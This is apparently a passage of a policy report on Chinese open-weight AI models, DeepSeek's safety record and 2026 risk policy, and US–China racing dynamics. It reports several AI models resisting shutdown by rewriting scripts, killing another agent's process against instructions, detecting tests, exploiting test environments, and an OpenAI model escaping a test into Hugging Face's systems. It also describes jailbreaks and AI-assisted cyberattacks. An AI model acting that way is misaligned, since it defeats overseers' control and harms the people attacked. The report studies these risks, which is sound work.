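In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The model could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. The measured gaps between leading American models and their Chinese or open followers can be used to forecast when anyone could download a similar model.

| Gap | Basis of the estimate | Forecast date of a downloadable equivalent |
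|---|---|---|
| 4 months | CAISI on the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.2; also Epoch AI's average for open models in 2026 | August 2026 |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | November 2026 |
| 8 months | CAISI on DeepSeek's V4 Pro | December 2026 |

Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the seven-month average to Congress that April. In September an American developer, which the chairs don't name, reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had about five months instead of seven.

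The chairs conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their own example barely supports this, since the gap in it is five months. But it does show that a gap of that length offers little reassurance when the ability is dangerous.

The five-month figure depends on treating the two models as equals, because one American company found them comparable at one kind of task. That company has an interest in restricting its Chinese competitors. On harder tasks, the defenders may have had more time. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at breaking into Chrome.

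It also counts from Anthropic's decision, although only organisations with access to Mythos Preview could use the whole period. Everyone else had to wait for them to find flaws and publish repairs. If finding and repairing a flaw takes two months and most customers need another four to install the repair, five months is a month too short, even for a flaw that somebody started looking for on the first day.

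Finally, the figure assumes that attackers had nothing comparable in the meantime. They might have stolen a closed model or used prompts to bypass the safeguards of a commercial one.

This example also shows how a slowdown could increase the harm from open weights. Suppose Anthropic had paused for three months before building Mythos Preview, and Z.ai had still reached the same ability in September. Defenders would have had two months instead of five. If Z.ai depended heavily on American models, its date would have slipped too, and defenders would have lost less time. Delaying only the general release helps defenders, because it keeps the model from attackers while defenders with early access continue to use it. People who want caution therefore have good reason to prefer such a delay to a pause in research, at least for this kind of danger.

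### How far the models spread

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, between January and September 2025. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting number, which was probably small because few people had heard of the company. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, or run software that downloads a new copy every day.

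DeepSeek released an updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October 2026, and in the following week it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there that week, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). That is more than twice as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

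These numbers overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for low prices, and large customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's users also run the models on other companies' servers. They benefit from open weights because several companies can host the same model and compete on price, but they don't get a permanent copy of their own.

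House committees spent seven months asking Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, how they used Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include this use.

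The chairs compare the spread of these models to that of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is fair about the difficulty of replacement, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. It is less fair about Chinese control. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A foreign supplier can also stop supporting its equipment, whereas open weights can't be recalled after release. That makes them dangerous in a criminal's hands, but it also prevents Beijing from switching off a model that an American company has already downloaded.

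The dependence the chairs fear would come from companies needing new versions of the models. They report that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a company that wants the next model may have to accept those terms. This commercial worry is reasonable, but it has little to do with whether open weights help someone cause a catastrophe.

### Harm traced to DeepSeek's models

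The best-documented case is the attack on South Korea's financial industry in late September and early October 2026. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that the attack had affected 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records by 14 October. The American security company CrowdStrike traced it to a server where the attacker had left working files open to view. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reported that the files showed ARTEX was running mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, and asked Claude to help find places to sell the stolen data.

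A DeepSeek model helped someone commit a serious crime, but it isn't clear whether the release of open weights did. ARTEX contains no language model of its own and connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). The attacker may have run V4.1-Flash from downloaded weights or paid for access to a hosted copy, and CrowdStrike's published findings don't show which. If it was a hosted copy, the company running it could have watched for abuse and closed the account, and the case would be another failure of monitoring. The banks' defences were also poor. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

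The same uncertainty applies to the other known cases. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found intruders using DeepSeek's V4-Pro together with Anthropic's Claude Code. They had stolen employee data from a Thai government system and broken into an Afghan government complaints service, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). In October Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used the ARTEX tool against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days (Cornelißen, *ARTEX*, 2026). CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of the organisations. The campaign began nine days after ARTEX's author withdrew the tool. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the models as DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". That wording fits a paid service better than a private copy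 but doesn't rule out either.

AI does seem to be increasing the number of attacks. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. But hackers who work for the Chinese state could probably use Chinese models even if nobody published the weights. Open weights matter more for criminals and terrorists whom no developer would knowingly serve. In the South Korean, Hunt.io and Vapor Panda cases, the attackers combined DeepSeek with at least one other company's commercial model. Without DeepSeek, they might have paid more or been refused more often, but they would still have had another model to use.

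The most serious predictions about open weights have not come true in any publicly known case. No one has linked DeepSeek's weights to a biological weapon, the danger Amodei described in February 2025, or to an attack that killed people. No one has shown that a hidden flaw in a DeepSeek model gave the Chinese government access to an American company's systems.

This lack of reports is only modestly reassuring, because misuse of open weights is harder to see. Anthropic can search its records for customers who misuse Claude, but someone who runs DeepSeek's models on private hardware leaves no records with the company. CrowdStrike learned which models the Korean attacker used because the attacker was careless. A more careful attacker might have used downloaded weights without anyone finding out.

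### For and against openness

People who favour open weights argue first that outsiders can examine what they can download. For example, Will DePue found traces of banned Blackwell chips in the published weights of DeepSeek's V4, and CAISI could test DeepSeek's models on its own machines. Outsiders can't do the same with Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models. But the House chairs warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and nobody can yet work out from a model's weights what it will do in every situation.

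Defenders can also use open models in ways that a cautious company would block. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hall reports that the company then used a Chinese open model instead. A closed developer could solve part of this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some developers do, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

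Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also makes a political argument. He dislikes the prospect of a few companies holding the most powerful AI systems, and doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people once equivalents are free to download. He is right about abilities that have already spread. But until an open equivalent exists, the closed developer's restrictions give defenders a head start, as with Mythos Preview. Open releases by a company that trails the leaders also do less against concentrated power than they may seem to, because they spread older abilities while the newest stay with the companies that built them.

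Critics of open weights mainly object that the developer gives up control over misuse. If it discovers a problem with the model after publishing the weights, the discovery protects only the people who choose to act on it. The objection is stronger for more capable models. Publishing R1 was probably a small risk, because R1 added little to the harm a determined person could already do. Publishing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be reckless, and a developer that misjudged how dangerous its model was couldn't recall the weights.

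Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, thinks safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. ARTEX supports his view, since it turned several companies' models into hacking agents. Better defences around banks and hospitals would help against both open and closed models, but they take time to build, and each release by a follower reduces the time available.

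Openness may also help the follower keep up. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks China's open ecosystem lets its developers innovate "close to the frontier" despite limited computing power, according to The News. If so, publishing weights not only makes misuse easier but also raises q1, the rival's chance of overtaking a leader that slows down.

### What R1 changed in American practice

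On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing some of its models' weights. Altman replied that he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't OpenAI's highest priority.

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". To simulate a malicious user, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This is a much better test of an open model than a jailbreak,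 because a person with the weights can train the refusals away.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also called for leading American open models "founded on American values", partly because such models could become global standards if people around the world built on them. The argument was mostly about influence, with DeepSeek as the obvious competitor.

R1 was probably one of several causes of this change. Meta had been publishing its Llama models since 2023, and many American developers had long wanted OpenAI to do the same. The change was also limited. OpenAI kept its best models closed, and a month after both V3.1 and gpt-oss were out, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on most of CAISI's tests. In November 2026 the House chairs still found that America had no open model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

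Their first group of recommendations is to build an American one. This makes sense if the danger is dependence on China, but it does nothing about misuse, because a criminal could strip the safeguards from an equally capable American model for much the same price. OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss suggests a middle course, in which a developer tests how much harm a malicious user could do with a model before publishing it, and publishes only a model much less capable than its best. But a model that far behind the frontier may not win customers from the Chinese ones.

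### Beijing's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26 (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). The draft's AI controls target top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents (DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

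The commerce ministry gave reasons that an American safety researcher might also give. It wanted to prevent "losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation", and warned that people could use AI-generated malicious code to attack critical infrastructure (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026)). The proposal also came while Beijing and Washington were discussing how to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. But the same draft covers methods for making solar panels, which suggests that protecting Chinese industry was also a motive. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

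The controls would exempt technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, which nobody could recall anyway. They would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access to those models through programming interfaces (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to its best model, as long as the model ran on the company's own servers.

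A company could escape the controls by releasing a model before anyone classified it, unless publishing new weights itself counted as an export. In that case, the strongest Chinese models might reach the rest of the world only as hosted services, with filters that the developer can update and accounts that it can close. Foreign companies would keep their existing copies, but these would fall further behind with each new generation of models.

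The public consultation closed on 15 November. Strict rules would address the misuse that open weights allow, and might give defenders more time than the five months they had after Mythos Preview. They would not stop a Chinese developer from building a dangerous system for its own use or the government's.

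## Whether DeepSeek became more cautious

The break-even formula uses a single level of danger, r, for the rival, as if a careless company would always stay careless. DeepSeek showed little sign of becoming more cautious for most of the nearly two years after R1. But between August and December 2026, it released a model with much better safeguards, paid an outside group to test that model for dangerous abilities, and published its first policy on catastrophic risk.

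### Promises and rules before 2026

When DeepSeek released R1, it had no published policy on what it would do if a model became dangerous. It does appear to have been one of the 17 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments issued in December 2024 by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. Signatories agreed to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about their precautions, but the commitments did not specify any capability that would stop a release. R1 came out a month after the commitments were issued, with weak safeguards.

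The rules that bound DeepSeek, including the security assessments China has required since 2023, dealt mainly with content and applied to services offered to the public. They gave DeepSeek much less reason to worry about what people might do with downloaded weights or whether a model could evade its developers' control.

Some Chinese institutions were studying those dangers. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, released safety tests of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but CAICT anonymises most of the results. Outsiders therefore can't use them to judge DeepSeek. A later CAICT report, summarised in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, warned that open-source communities make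 misuse easier, citing black-market tools that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The most relevant document was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory first published in 2025. Under it, developers should define red lines, which a model's risk must never cross, and yellow lines, which give early warning. China also gained a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but neither the association nor the framework could stop DeepSeek from releasing a model. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the association's arrival a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, though they expected it to face substantial challenges at home.

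### Two assessments in the autumn of 2026

V4's release in April 2026 suggested that DeepSeek's priorities had hardly changed. *Security Stress Test*, by the American research group FAR.AI, found that attackers with little skill could almost always get past V4-Pro's safeguards on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unaltered, so DeepSeek had either missed a known weakness or left it alone.

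DeepSeek released an updated version, V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August, again under the MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026). Concordia AI later tested this model, while Fangcun AI tested the smaller V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October. The two assessments are easy to confuse because in both, the model interfered with its own shutdown about four times in ten. The details below of Fangcun AI's test come from Reuters, and those of Concordia AI's test come from its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

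| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4-Pro-0813 |
| Relation to DeepSeek | No funding, free computing or special access | Paid by DeepSeek, which had no say over the findings |
| Shutdown result | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning | Rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without service filters |
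| Result with a precaution | 2% when told to allow the shutdown | 12% with service filters |

Fangcun, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API to see whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But in one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

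The fall from 39% to 2% supports that reading. A model acting mainly to keep itself running would probably have ignored the instruction too. V4.1 Flash seems to have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task unless instructed otherwise. This fault is easier to correct, since a developer can add the instruction to every task. It is still a fault, because people won't foresee every situation in which an agent should stop, and the agent that killed another program disobeyed a clear instruction.

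Concordia tested five areas of risk: biological, chemical, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It compared DeepSeek's August model, V4-Pro-0813, with the April version and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The August model was much safer than the April one, and its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people with laboratory problems. Its ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods was limited.

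The safeguards were still fragile. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Service filters recovered 18 to 47 of those points, and with the filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open models. Downloaded copies don't have these filters, so the relevant shutdown figure for them is 40% rather than 12%.

Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested, which could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects a test, in which case the true rates of bad behavior are higher. Or it might treat a contrived shutdown test as a puzzle to solve, and would behave differently with a real system. Concordia found signs of this awareness especially often in its shutdown tests, so the 40% figure is one of its less certain results.

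Concordia also saw V4-Pro-0813 look for shortcuts, by searching for answers directly or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. DeepSeek's September technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), explains that the researchers cut off internet access and removed the history of code changes so that the model could not cheat on coding tests. In that passage the company treats cheating as a threat to accurate scores, but someone worried about losing control of AI would also see it as a warning about the model.

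The assessments are evidence about DeepSeek's models, and Concordia's is also evidence about the company. Concordia designed and interpreted the tests, agreed in advance to a fee that didn't depend on the results, and published findings that embarrassed its client. Still, a consultancy that hopes for more work has some reason to be lenient. Fangcun also has commercial ties, since it tested a model for Tencent within weeks of its DeepSeek report. Neither assessment proves that DeepSeek's models are harder to control than American ones. Concordia's key findings give no shutdown rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and r depends on a comparison with an American developer in a hurry.

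### The policy of 3 December 2026

Eight days after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to harm society as a whole. It covers four:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological harm;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model.

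刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to. Its testers therefore ask what a model can do in each area, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether protections reduce the risk enough. They ask these questions separately for models that DeepSeek runs on its own servers and for weights it plans to publish, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model without service filters.

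The results place the model at one of three levels. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area, so mediocre results in other areas don't mask a dangerous capability in one.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
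| L2 | Equal to or above the best open model, but below the best closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict protections and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and committee approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the model's remaining risk comes to a level the company considers unacceptable. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to the red-line categories in the second version of the framework by Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory. Staff must record the severity and likelihood of each harm, along with their own uncertainty. They must also estimate how much the release would add to existing dangers, both by itself and together with other releases. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek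 can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

A new ethics committee oversees all this. Its seven or more members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. Each new model's public description must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those of any outside tests, and give the reasons for release.

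The policy covers publication more than development. It commits DeepSeek to protecting its weights from theft, but its levels determine who may receive a finished model and under what conditions. None of them requires the company to stop training a more capable one. The policy therefore addresses the misuse of open weights better than the fear that a careless company will finish first and lose control of a system in its own laboratory.

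### One model at three levels

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is excellent at hacking and weak in the other three areas. On an invented scale of hacking ability, it scores 101, while the best closed model scores 100 and the best open one 92. As competitors release new models, the best closed and open scores each rise by one point a month, so the best open model is always eight months behind the best closed one. CAISI placed V4 Pro about that far behind the frontier.

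| Month | Best closed model | Best open model | DeepSeek's model | Level for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 101 | L3 |
| 4 | 104 | 96 | 101 | L2 |
| 10 | 110 | 102 | 101 | L1 |

At the start, DeepSeek's testers remove the filters and find that the model can break into most of the networks they try. They can't document that it is safely below the red line, so DeepSeek doesn't release the weights. It may still sell access to the model through its own servers if a separate assessment finds that filters and monitoring there reduce the risk enough.

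After four months, the model no longer matches the best closed ones. The committee can now approve publication if the red-line analysis is favorable and DeepSeek has added protections, preferably ones that still work after the model is downloaded. DeepSeek might first release it to a small group of defenders to give them time to repair their systems. By month ten, another company's open model is better at hacking, and DeepSeek can publish its own after an ordinary assessment.

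Nothing about the model changed in those ten months. The levels are relative, so the threshold rises as other developers advance. DeepSeek can defend this by arguing that criminals who can already download a better hacking model gain little from a slightly worse one. But a hospital that could not withstand attacks using the model at the start may be no better defended ten months later. And if every developer reasons this way, each release helps to justify the next. The requirement to consider the combined effect of many releases could prevent this, although DeepSeek decides how much weight to give that effect.

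The rule also makes DeepSeek's caution depend on its least cautious competitor. If another Chinese company published a model scoring 102 in month two, DeepSeek's model would drop immediately to L1. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with DeepSeek in the position of the careful developer.

A pause by the American leaders would have the opposite effect. If the best closed model stayed at 100 and nobody published a stronger open one, DeepSeek's model and every better successor would remain at L3 for as long as the pause lasted. DeepSeek would then face stricter publishing rules just as it took the lead. But it could still build those successors, so the pause would do more to keep dangerous weights away from criminals than to keep DeepSeek from finishing first.

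For now, the stricter levels may place no burden on DeepSeek. In Concordia's results, V4-Pro-0813 was behind the best open model in every area. If the policy had existed in August, the model would apparently have been at L1 in every area, despite its fragile safeguards and its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts. The levels depend on a model's dangerous abilities, and weak safeguards affect them only once those abilities are near the frontier.

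### DeepSeek as its own judge

DeepSeek chooses the models it compares itself with, runs the tests, judges where the red line is and decides whether the safety margin is large enough. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of that margin. The committee that approves a release includes people from the model and product teams, who presumably want their work released. Liang still controls the company, and nobody outside it can enforce the policy or stop him from rewriting it. Liu also doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

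How strict the policy is could depend heavily on which models DeepSeek uses as references. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and American companies withhold some of their strongest models altogether. If DeepSeek compares itself only with closed models it can easily test, the bar for L3 will be lower than the true frontier, and the policy will be stricter than it looks. If it relies on American companies' published scores, which may be higher than those its own testers would obtain, the bar will be higher and the policy looser.

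Licensing is another weakness. The policy lists licence terms and acceptable-use rules among the protections for published weights, but DeepSeek has released its main models under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Stricter terms would mostly influence companies that host the model for others, since a criminal would ignore them.

Outsiders can see whether the next model comes with the promised statement, repeat the tests on the downloaded weights, and compare their results with DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek released an L2 model without describing a test with the filters off, that would be an obvious breach. Holding back weights that it could have gained from releasing would be stronger evidence of caution than anything the company has published so far.

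### Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek's policy is more detailed than the steps its Chinese competitors are known to have taken, though they were ahead in other ways. ChinaTechNews reports that it has been described as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open weights.

*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. This timing is an advantage over DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia, because a test before release can still stop the release. Concordia's report on V4-Pro-0813 came out three months after the model became publicly available to download. DeepSeek's new policy requires an assessment before every release but doesn't require an outsider to do it.

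Alibaba's and Moonshot's models had stronger refusals than DeepSeek's for part of 2026. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment by Neo Research, a small independent laboratory, with a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", which tells a model to ignore its safety training. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted it, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro did not. One old jailbreak is an easy test, and the result doesn't show how these companies would handle a much more powerful system. It does show that DeepSeek could have done better in the spring of 2026 with methods its competitors were using.

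### Why DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's own explanation is that models have become more powerful. The policy's opening, reproduced in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), says that abilities have risen sharply and that research increasingly finds frontier models capable of causing systemic harm. DeepSeek had recently seen harm involving its own model, since the attacker who broke into South Korean financial firms that autumn relied mainly on V4.1-Flash. But greater ability can't be the whole reason, because DeepSeek was the first to publish a policy of this kind even though Moonshot and Z.ai had models with more dangerous abilities than V4-Pro-0813.

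Pressure from Beijing fits the policy's timing and subject better. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that could restrict the release of strong open models, and its consultation closed 18 days before DeepSeek published the policy. In it, DeepSeek argues at length that open weights are good for research, the economy, transparency and defence against attacks. A company that wants to keep releasing open models has an obvious interest in showing officials that it can tell safe models from dangerous ones itself. The committee's name and size are further evidence, because China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology also require at least seven members. This evidence is circumstantial, and DeepSeek may have been preparing the policy before the government proposed the controls.

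Foreign customers may have influenced its wording. The phrase "systemic risk" is central to the European Union's AI Act, and the act's code of practice names almost the same four dangers as DeepSeek does. The act places extra duties, including risk assessment and adversarial testing, on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. V3 needed about a third of that. DeepSeek has not disclosed the figure for V4, and Tech Jacks Solutions treats it as an open question whether V4 crosses the threshold. A European business could also more easily justify using a model with a risk statement and an outside assessment, though ChinaTechNews expects some users to need their own tests.

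Western competitors, as well as customers, influenced DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks with levels of risk in 2023, and both announced pauses or delays for safety in November 2026. Those announcements can't have started DeepSeek's change of course, because DeepSeek had improved V4-Pro by August and must have hired Concordia well before its report appeared on 25 November. DeepSeek more likely drew on the 2023 frameworks, adapting them to its position as a follower that publishes its weights. The early American frameworks tied precautions mainly to what a model could do, whereas DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies' models can already do.

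Of these explanations, pressure from Beijing probably accounts best for the policy's timing, and European and American examples for its form. DeepSeek's motive matters for r. A company that fears its own models should grow more careful as they improve, including with systems it never releases, whereas one trying to satisfy officials and customers will be careful about what they can see, and may stop if they lose interest. Outside pressure can still help, because governments can increase it, and South Korea's privacy regulator had already shown that DeepSeek responds to specific demands.

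The change should lower anyone's estimate of r somewhat. R1's jailbreak results raised the illustrative chance that DeepSeek is reckless from 50% to 60%. If half of reckless companies and 90% of careful ones would by now have commissioned an assessment like Concordia's and adopted a policy like this one, that chance falls to about 45%. It doesn't fall further because even a reckless company might publish a policy that requires no sacrifice. A stronger test will come if V5, which DeepSeek plans to train in 2027, equals the best closed models in one of the four areas. DeepSeek would then have to document a safety margin or withhold the weights.

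## What American developers did with a rival close behind

A developer with a close rival may rush its releases and cut safety work, or keep going when it would otherwise slow down. The evidence that DeepSeek made American companies rush releases and cut safety work in 2025 is weak. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, although Chinese models were about as close behind them as R1 had been.

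### The months after R1

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The company released o3-mini four days later, on the schedule Altman had given before R1 came out. He had said on 17 January that it would ship in a couple of weeks.

OpenAI shortened its safety testing around then. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, compared with about six months for GPT-4. The newspaper attributed the change to competition, but the competitors it named were Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, not DeepSeek.

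Other decisions that year were more cautious. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse than its earlier models had, and in July, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss to run more tests. Anthropic added these protections even though it thought the American lead had shrunk. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that R1 had temporarily cut that lead from 18 months to six, a much larger drop than Epoch AI's index shows.

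### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the policy that sets out what the company will do about dangerous capabilities. The version of 15 April 2025 has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, on four conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the other developer did this;
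- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it announces the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause came three months after R1, but Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 already allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention DeepSeek or China, and R1 was probably not capable enough to trigger it. A more plausible trigger would be the open Z.ai model that, in September 2026, could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

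The reasoning is fairly sound for misuse. If a criminal can download a model that will help with an attack, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request. The same reasoning fails for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can control is an additional danger, whatever a rival has already released. OpenAI must also stay stricter than the careless developer, but only slightly. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy has a similar weakness, since its rules for publishing a model loosen as other companies' open models improve.

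### Competition among American companies

DeepSeek added one competitor to an already crowded field. Amodei told ChinaTalk after R1's release that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. Each of those American companies therefore already had at least two domestic rivals competing for the same customers, investors and engineers.

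People inside the companies complained about this domestic race. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In a post reproduced in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". AI Impacts, a research group, asked why Altman, Musk, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who all say AI could be catastrophic and who run or own leading developers, couldn't simply agree to pause. It acknowledged that China's leader would have to agree too, but doubted that this was as hard as people assume.

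The argument about China seems to have influenced American politics more than the companies' own schedules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that a policy delaying American releases by even a month "could add significant risk to American leadership", as The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. President Trump refused to slow down because "we’re leading China by a lot", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Yet a large lead would also let American developers slow down without falling behind.

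### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

| Company | Date in 2026 | What it stopped or delayed | Reason | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
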